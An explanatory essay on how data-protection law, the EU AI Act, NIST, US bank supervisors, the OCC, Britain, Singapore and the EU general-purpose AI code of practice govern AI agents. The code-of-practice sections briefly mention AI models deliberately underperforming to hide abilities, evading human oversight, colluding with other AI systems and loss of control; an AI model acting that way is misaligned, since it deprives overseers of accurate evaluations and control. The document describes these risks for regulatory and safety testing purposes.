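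The Spanish guidance concerns duties that already bind the hospital under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, by Iglesias, says that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) has to design and document the data flows. *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that introducing an agent into an existing process will often change the processing enough to require reassessing compliance. The hospital therefore can't assume that its old assessment of the mail system covers an agent that reads the mail.

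Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer whose agent rejects job applicants on its own could break this rule today, before the AI Act's high-risk duties start. The decisions may still count as solely automated if a manager approves every rejection without reading it.

The American approach focuses more on technical standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which launched the initiative on 17 February, sets out work on industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The initiative aims to speed up the adoption of agents as well as to make them secure, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises only voluntary guidelines. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE,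 used a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to consult companies on basic questions, such as how to identify an agent on their networks.

NIST followed the concept paper with its August blog post, which drew on replies to the paper, and in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work after an incident, which could also help a hospital that has just used the stop button.

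In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, and its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. None of these publications is a finished technical standard for vendors to build to. Singapore's framework is probably the most useful of the three for a hospital that has to set up an agent this month.

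### What providers and deployers have to do

If the office agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires the vendor to design the approval screen, the stop control and any other oversight measures, or to tell the hospital which ones to set up. Under Article 26, the hospital has to appoint competent overseers and give them the necessary support, follow the vendor's instructions, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant.

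Article 26 lets the hospital decide how to organise its staff for oversight. It could appoint one person to oversee the agents in all twenty departments and argue that it had complied. An authority could reply that someone overseeing 8,000 actions a day lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no limit on how many actions one person can oversee.

The 2024 text could place two further duties on the hospital. If the hospital provides a public service, it must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must include how human oversight will work. If a decision based on the agent's output significantly affects an applicant, she can ask the hospital to explain the system's role in it.

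These duties are lighter than the vendor's. The hospital doesn't have to test the agent on the hospital's own work or measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. The Act also doesn't expressly require it to remove permissions the agent doesn't need, unless the vendor's instructions call for this. Yet the hospital is often in the best position to do all three, because its administrator controls the settings and its managers choose the tasks. IMDA asks much more of deployers, including least-privilege access and regular audits of human approvals, but its framework is voluntary.

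If careful wording has kept the agent out of the high-risk category, Articles 14 and 26 don't apply. The hospital still has its duties under data protection law, and the AI Act's transparency rules may require it to label some AI-generated content. Withdrawing the agent's permission to send mail would take the hospital a few minutes, but the AI Act wouldn't require it to do so.

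## Bank model-risk guidance and its exclusion of agents

The AI Act puts most of the testing on the vendor, while American bank supervisors put much more of it on the user. Since 2011 they have advised banks to check the models they rely on, including the ones they buy, so banks have long practice at the checking a hospital would have to do on its office agent. But the supervisors left agents out when they rewrote their guidance in April 2026.

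The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that before the crisis, banks trusted complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people challenged those models.

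On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for departing from it, though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

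### A credit-scoring model under SR 26-2

The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". For example, a bank might use a model to estimate how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year.

Model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, such as "estimates twelve-month default risk on personal loans of up to $20,000". If the bank later wants to use the model for car loans, it should consider analysing the new use and reviewing its controls. This is simpler than the AI Act's rules on changes of purpose, because the same organisation picks the new use and checks it.

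Before a model is first used, validators normally check its conceptual soundness, or whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. They might object, for example, that the bank built the model on loans from years of low unemployment. If a model is too complicated to judge from theory, they can compare it with other models or use tools that show which inputs affect its score most.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the bank makes 10,000 loans, each with an estimated default risk of 2%, it should expect about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14 if borrowers default independently. If 260 borrowers default, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the bank would check whether the economy has worsened or the model needs recalibrating.

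Total defaults can also match the forecast when the model no longer works. Suppose the model gave 5,000 loans a 1% chance of default and another 5,000 a 3% chance, so the bank expected 50 defaults in the first group and 150 in the second. If each group has 100, the total is still 200, but the model is no longer separating safe borrowers from risky ones. The bank can detect this only because the model gave a probability for each loan. The bank still can't check the predictions for applicants it turned down, since it never learns whether they would have repaid.

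Defaults take a year to show up, so the bank also monitors things that change sooner, such as the mix of applicants. It keeps an inventory of its models with enough information to understand their risks, individually and together. For example, if six models rely on the same income data, an error in that data could affect all six.

The agencies also want "effective challenge" from people who can judge the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks at least the independence and the standing. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about which department does it.

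How much of this work a bank does depends on the model's materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much business relies on it. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and monitor whether it becomes material.

### Footnote 3

In the third footnote of SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other AI models, including most credit-scoring models.

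Soon afterwards, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that technologies like AI "may require a different approach". She expected other governance practices to support banks' use of agents in the meantime.

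Many agents would probably have fallen outside the definition of a model anyway, because a reply to a customer or a transfer between accounts isn't a quantitative estimate. But the agencies based the exclusion on technology, so the footnote also excludes systems that the old methods would suit. If a bank uses a language model to estimate an applicant's probability of default from bank statements, it can compare the estimates with later defaults, just as it does for its credit scorer.

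The guidance can also cover only part of a single decision. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent for a larger overdraft, and the agent enters her income into a credit-scoring model. The scoring model is in scope, but the agent isn't. If the agent enters her annual income as her monthly income, the model will overstate her creditworthiness, and a later outcomes analysis may attribute the error to the model instead of the agent.

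### An agent that moves money

A bank could use an agent to answer customers' questions and carry out their instructions. A customer types, "Pay my rent and put whatever's left into savings." The agent pays her landlord $1,400 and moves the remaining $600. The next morning her insurance payment fails because the account is empty.

The bank can't use outcomes analysis here because the agent made no forecast to compare with a result. It can check that the money went to the right accounts, but whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the customer meant by "left", which a bank clerk might have clarified by asking about upcoming bills.

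The bank can still count disputed payments, and it will hear about most within days, much sooner than it hears about defaults. But the credit scorer's own estimates gave the bank an expected count of 200 defaults, and the bank has no comparable figure for an agent's disputed payments, so someone has to pick a limit and defend it.

The bank could create the missing estimate by having the agent estimate, before each payment, how likely the customer is to dispute it. The bank could then compare these figures with actual disputes. I wouldn't rely on this yet, because most models' confidence scores were poor indicators of which answers were wrong in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

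Monitoring works in part, but an average error rate can hide the errors that matter. Suppose the agent makes 200,000 payments a month and gets 20 wrong at $300 each, or $6,000 in total. The next month it gets 15 wrong, but one of them is for $400,000. The error rate has improved, but the bank has misdirected almost seventy times as much money.

Conceptual soundness is harder to establish because no financial theory explains why a model trained largely to predict text should handle rent payments well. The agencies accept comparison with other models as a substitute for theory, and a bank could similarly compare the agent with its clerks on the same 500 past requests. Validators can also examine the design around the model, such as whether the payment system independently checks the payee and the amount.

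A statement of purpose such as "helps customers with their banking" is as vague as the hospital agent's "office work". It becomes useful if the bank turns it into limits that the payment system enforces, such as allowing payments only to existing payees and capping them at $1,000 a day. The limits also give testers a finite list of things the agent must be unable to do.

The other parts of the guidance transfer well:

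- **Inventory.** A bank can list its agents, their owners, the accounts they can reach and the models they run on. The list may matter more than it does for credit models, because twenty agents on one developer's model could all change on the day of an update. It also has to include tools nobody approved, such as an AI browser extension that an employee installed.
- **Independent challenge.** A reviewer doesn't need a quantitative estimate to try to talk the agent into paying a stranger. The bank will need people with different skills from those of its credit statisticians, but they still need the independence and the authority to stop a launch.
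- **Checks on vendors.** The agencies already assume that a vendor may withhold its code and data, and they still want the bank to understand the product, validate it and monitor its results. A bank can run its own tests on an agent it can't look inside.

The last of these is worth doing because the bank will bear most of the loss. Vendor contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, according to the same American Banker essay, and insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies. On those terms, a bank that pays $200,000 a year for an agent could recover at most $200,000 from the vendor if the agent sent $5 million to the wrong accounts. The agencies are also revising their guidance on vendors. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced the proposal in September, and the agencies extended the comment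 period in November.

### Admission, postponement or gap

One view is that by excluding agents, the agencies admitted that the old methods don't fit them. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June essay in American Banker, makes this case most strongly, calling validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools that change after release, receive vendor updates and do jobs their developers never thought of.

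This argument has considerable merit, and Bowman's remarks about stretching the guidance support it. But the essay also applies it to fraud-detection models, which SR 26-2 still covers unless they are generative or agentic. SR 26-2 also lets banks use a model before validation is finished, provided they consider extra controls such as limits on its use. A bank can't validate everything an agent might do, but it can test whether an agent restricted to paying existing payees ever pays anyone else.

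The same essay also treats the exclusion as a postponement, since it predicts more guidance and notes that banks' other duties still apply. The footnote's phrase "novel and rapidly evolving" fits this reading best because it gives a reason to wait. On the day they published SR 26-2, the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

The third reading is that the agencies left a gap for banks to fill. The American Banker essay on unanswered questions argues that it was right to remove a framework that doesn't fit, but risky to put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges them, and many companies may struggle to answer. The essay cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature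 way of governing them.

These readings are compatible, but the third matters most in practice for a bank whose agent already talks to customers. The agencies expect the bank to have suitable controls but haven't told it which ones are enough. It is less clear how much harm the exclusion itself did. The guidance stopped being binding in April, so a bank determined to do the minimum might have done little more even if the guidance had still covered agents.

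Others disagree about whether the gap needs new law. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

### Questions from examiners

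Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a June Reuters report published in The Financial Express, describes how the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about human oversight, client data, vendors and their subcontractors, "kill switches", and plans for when a system fails.

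Most of these questions are about the parts of model-risk management that also apply to agents. The map is effectively an inventory, and vendors come up repeatedly. None of the reported questions is about comparing estimates with outcomes. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said that regulators were trying to understand what banks do and weren't yet prescribing anything.

The agencies appear not to have issued the request for information by early December, more than seven months after announcing it. As of 9 July, it was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

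On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework for its own examiners that takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI. In a footnote, the OCC explains that SR 26-2 covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI.

The framework sorts systems by what could go wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This avoids the odd result of footnote 3, which treats a credit scorer and a language model differently even when they do the same job.

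It also changes what a purpose statement contains. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment and after a material change: what the agent is and isn't for, who or what can invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it could take, and when a person may need to step in. For the rent-paying agent, such a document would be far more informative than "helps customers with their banking". The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which would catch the $400,000 payment.

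The OCC says some principles of model-risk management "may be instructive" for agents, with the scope and frequency of the work adapted to how fast a system changes and how unpredictable it is. The OCC is one of the three agencies that excluded agents from the guidance seven months earlier, and it is now partly returning to the guidance's ideas.

But the framework sets no expectations for banks. They aren't expected to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible bank will still read it to see what examiners may ask, but the framework doesn't specify which answers are good enough. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have a similar resource. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group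 published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain has kept AI inside its model-risk rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out its expectations in SS1/23. In slides for the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA describes these expectations as covering "all model types". It met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss how to apply them to AI and machine learning.

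Firms seem content with this. In a summary of three roundtables, the Bank of England (2026) reports that several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic and that most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since banks seldom ask for more rules. Breeden and Woods, two of the Bank's deputy governors, wrote to the Chancellor that participants also discussed the need for risk management to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI. SS1/23 does not explicitly exclude agents, but a British bank still has to work out for itself what outcomes analysis means for an agent that pays the rent.

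The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further on 7 October 2026, issuing guidelines that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions have to assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. They are also accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines take effect a year after publication, and institutions can phase them in.

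MAS hasn't settled the details for agents either. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that it will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. But its guidelines already cover agents, and banks in Singapore need to work out how to handle them by October 2027, whereas the American agencies excluded agents from their guidance and promised to ask questions.

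MAS is also addressing agents that banks don't deploy. Customers may soon use their own agents to make payments from their bank accounts, and some already do this crudely by giving an agent their passwords, which MAS has warned against. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that MAS is developing a common protocol that would let a bank verify an agent and find out what the customer has authorised it to do. An inventory or a vendor check wouldn't do this, because the bank didn't choose the customer's agent and may have no contract with its developer.

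## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

A bank may have no contract with the company whose model runs a customer's agent, and the hospital has none with the developer behind its office agent. The European Union can regulate those developers directly. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, however people later use them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties.

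### Rules for a model with no set purpose

When the Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it based developers' duties on the intended uses of their systems. That doesn't work well for a developer that sells one language model to an office-software vendor, a translation service and a games studio. The developer could truthfully say that it intended none of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Its customers would then be responsible for a model they couldn't inspect, and each would have to find the same flaws separately.

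The gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations. People used the same product for homework, legal letters and computer code. In the deal they reached in December 2023, lawmakers regulated the model separately from the products that companies build on it. If they had classified every such model as high-risk, a developer would have needed a conformity assessment for every conceivable use.

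All providers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider, while its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few with the most advanced models.

### Capability as the trigger

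The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

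Ranking every model by capability would be difficult, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per token for each parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that point after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

A developer can't avoid this trigger by changing its marketing materials. The exclusions that kept the office agent out of the high-risk category don't affect whether the trigger applies to the underlying model.

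But computing power is a crude measure of capability. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

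The definition may also stop covering a model too early. It compares each model with the best ones available, so a model near the top in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2028, even if it can still help somebody write the same malware. Restricting that one model would then achieve little, since attackers could use others. But no developer would have to address the risk that these models create together.

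### Four risks and an open search

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the safety and security chapter into ten commitments. A developer begins with a framework, a general account of how it will assess risks and what protections it will add as its models improve. Before it releases a model, it carries out a full assessment, which must cover four risks:

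- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes an attack or accident much easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

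The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It does this by working through lists of possible causes: 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning; 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias; and 13 circumstances, such as the tools the model can use.

Unlike the nurse classifier's vendor, who considers what could go wrong in the product's intended use, the model's developer starts from what the model can do and asks who could be harmed. This is the biggest change from the classifier's path.

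For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios, such as a criminal giving an agent a web browser and a command line and asking it to find hospitals with outdated software and break into their systems. The developer has to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate", so two developers' estimates may be impossible to compare.

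### Testing with tools attached

The developer can use fixed sets of questions, but it must also do open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

The tests also have to reveal what the model can actually do. Samwald and colleagues require testers to match the skill of the attackers in each scenario and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model, including its software and tools. For a model that vendors will build into office agents, testers would need to connect something like a mailbox, a file store and a browser. Tests without a command line may miss a model's ability to break into a network because the model can only describe the steps.

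Where appropriate, testing teams should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to write malware, testers learn that a safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do for somebody who got around it. Testers must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability.

The developer has to show that results are valid outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. This makes the developer address whether test scores predict behaviour, though it doesn't settle the question. Article 15, which governs the nurse classifier, requires an accuracy figure but no similar evidence that the figure holds outside the test.

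### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and decides what protections a model needs at each tier. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a model on 20 simulated company networks, and that the developer's second cyber tier begins when a model can break into half of them without help. The new model breaks into 7, or 35%. With 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%, which includes the 50% threshold. The testers may also have missed a technique that a patient attacker would find.

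The margin is meant to cover this kind of uncertainty. If the developer treats the tier as reached at 25%, the model needs stronger protections, such as checks on which customers may use its cyber abilities, but if the line is at 45%, it needs nothing extra. The code requires an "appropriate" margin, and the developer would probably describe either one that way.

At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one. This keeps a framework from running out of tiers as models improve, but it also lets the company that wants to release the model decide where the next tier starts. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

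METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for safety frameworks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code but warns that the example may not fully adhere to it.

### Evaluators, reports and incidents

The developer must normally also have independent outsiders test the model. The testers can't depend on the developer financially, and they need relevant expertise and enough access, time and computing power. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

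There are two exceptions. A model needs no outside tests for a risk if it is at least about as safe as an earlier reference model. The developer can also go ahead without outside tests if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer could easily find nobody qualified, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence evaluators need.

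The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report includes the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all test results relevant to the risks. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the developer has interpreted the scores correctly.

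As with the nurse classifier, the company itself decides whether to release the model, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first. The office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, but if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full version may follow up to 15 business days later.

After release, the developer must update the report if the report's safety argument no longer holds. Grounds for an update include new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in the products that use the model, and a near miss. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer also normally sends an update every six months.

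The code requires a model's developer to check whether its reasons for calling the model safe are still true. This suits agents better than the rule on substantial modifications, which requires the office agent's vendor to work out whether it foresaw a change when it did the original assessment.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. They have fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

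| Tool for a classifier | What the code does with it |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools take its place |
| Fixed test set | Keeps it, and adds open-ended tests with tools and tests by outsiders |
| Model card | Expands it into a report for the AI Office |
| Approval before release | Keeps it as the developer's own decision, based on limits the developer sets |
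| New assessment after a substantial modification | Requires updates when the safety argument weakens, and regular ones for top models |
| Human review of outputs | Contains no general duty; weak oversight counts as a source of risk |
| Monitoring after release | Extends it to other companies' products and to near misses |

### What the chapter covers of agents

Samwald and colleagues state that the chapter is for models, not for the systems that companies build with them, but much of it is about agents. The list of capabilities includes working autonomously, using tools, operating a computer and evading human oversight. The list of tendencies includes colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. A developer that sells its own agent has to monitor the model inside that product.

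This is more than the rest of the Act offers for a risk such as collusion. The office agent's vendor can test its own product but has little access to the payroll firm's agent. If both agents run on the same developer's model, the developer could test two copies of that model together before either vendor builds anything.

The chapter mostly does not cover ordinary mistakes. It also does not cover models without systemic risk, although the small models that Bisconti and colleagues tested on office work often left files in an unsafe state. Neither the agent's vendor nor the hospital has duties under the chapter unless it also provides a model with systemic risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as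 one possible topic for its future work.

### The hospital's agent

Suppose the office agent runs on a frontier model whose developer has signed the code. Before release, the developer gives the model a test mailbox and finds that it can write fraudulent emails good enough to fool most staff. The developer adds a filter and has outsiders try to get past it. The hospital benefits from this work but may never hear about it.

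Then the ward manager asks the agent to rank forty nurses by their CVs. The developer hasn't tested the model for that task, and the code probably doesn't require it to. The code's testing rules cover systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced models, and the hospital's old classifier can rank CVs too. A nurse may miss out on a job because of a bad ranking, even though the ranking isn't a systemic risk.

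Harming many people is not enough to make a risk systemic under the Act. If 2,000 hospitals used agents built on the same model, and each wrongly passed over three nurses a year because they had trained abroad, 6,000 nurses would be affected each year. The harm would have spread at scale and would concern a fundamental right. Samwald and colleagues list non-discrimination among the subjects to consider. But the definition also requires a link to high-impact capabilities, and a developer could argue that a much weaker model would have shown the same bias. The best reply is that employers only trust agents with this work because the models have become so capable, but a court might not accept that as the link the Act requires.

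Incident reporting might reach further. If the ranking broke equality law, it could count as a serious incident, and the developer would have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Under the code, the developer must tell vendors and users about any direct channels for reporting such incidents. The hospital could use these channels to inform the developer, which otherwise knows nothing about its nurses, but somebody at the hospital would first have to notice the pattern.

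The outcome changes again if the vendor moves the agent to a small model to save money. The manager can type the same request, and the agent can still read and send mail. But the small model's developer would have no duty under this chapter to assess systemic risks, test the model with tools or report incidents.

### Single requests and long tasks

One criticism of the chapter is that it suits single harmful requests better than long tasks. When someone asks a model for help with a weapon, the model either gives it or doesn't, and testers can count the answers. Two of the four risks are about "enabling" attacks, which fits this kind of request. But an agent can do harm over weeks without ever receiving a harmful request, as when the hospital's agent gradually collects 300 notes that bias it against recent graduates.

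The code addresses part of this fairly well. It lists long-term planning as a possible source of risk and requires every developer to assess the risk of loss of control. Its description of manipulation emphasizes multi-turn conversations. Testers may use simulations and long tasks, and developers must give the AI Office the full record of a run if it is important for understanding a risk.

But the code allows these methods more often than it requires them, and it also lists question-and-answer sets as acceptable examples. Twenty business days is also long enough to watch an agent work through a long project, but too short to watch it collect notes for six months. Testers could instead load six months of invented notes into its memory, which would be much quicker than waiting. A developer that ran only short tests could still argue that they were appropriate for weapons or cyber risks, but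 they would be harder to defend for loss of control.

### What a signature is worth in law

Commentators often overstate the legal effect of following the code. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, states that regulators will assume that providers who follow the code meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, which is a stronger claim than the Act's wording supports.

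Article 53(4) covers the duties of all general-purpose model providers, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for systemic risk. Both work in the same way:

- Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
- A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard receives a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty.
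- A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider can follow the code to help show that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it broke the Act. Samwald and colleagues write in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

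Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps with the drafting of codes of practice. Together with the AI Board, which represents the member states, it assesses whether the codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could also approve a code and give it general validity in the EU. Neither the assessment nor the approval makes a code a harmonised standard.

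Signing still has considerable practical advantages. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, so signatories know roughly what officials will ask for. A company that hasn't signed has to explain its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

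### Signatories and what they publish

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the code. The Act's duties also bind providers that didn't sign, but models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

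It is harder to find out how well the signatories keep their promises. The AI Office gets full Model Reports, while the public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove commercially sensitive information from the summary. Researchers outside the AI Office therefore have to judge the companies mostly by their frameworks and system cards.

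Those frameworks didn't all cover the same risks when the code appeared. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, three months before the code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework that September, though the timing doesn't prove that the code was the reason. The code's fixed list of risks makes such differences between frameworks easy to spot.

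A developer's safety framework isn't evidence about a particular product. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied came from developers with a published safety framework, but few of the agents had published test results. The study also covers many companies to which the code's safety and security chapter doesn't apply.

Outside critics see the lack of verification as the main weakness. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, two other organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

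### Commitment 8 and the meaning of "suitable"

Many of the code's duties depend on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "suitable". In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report meant to make one of these duties more precise. It covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

The commitment requires each company to make somebody responsible for managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it at board level, and giving the board assurance that the process is adequate. The code lets each company assign these four jobs in a way that is "suitable" for its structure.

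The report interprets this wording using the usual methods of EU law, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into priorities and a detailed checklist.

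The code gives an example of an acceptable arrangement. A head of research may be responsible for the risks that research creates, but the executive who monitors them, such as a chief risk officer, must not also be in charge of research or products. This separation is close to the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors want, and an official can check it on an organisation chart.

A checklist should make it harder for a company to claim that its existing practices satisfy a vague duty. But it can't show whether the chief risk officer could stop a profitable release. The AI Office would have to check that by looking at past decisions, such as how often an objection led to a delay. The "appropriate" safety margin matters more for the public than how the company assigns responsibility for risk, and it would be harder to turn into a checklist because the right margin depends on how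 good the tests are.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model to test it, require safety measures, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, under the Act, the Commission is meant to escalate through these powers in sequence. The Commission still describes informal technical talks with providers as its first choice.

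The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" approach of the first year. The AI Office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model, such as the office agent's vendor, to report problems.

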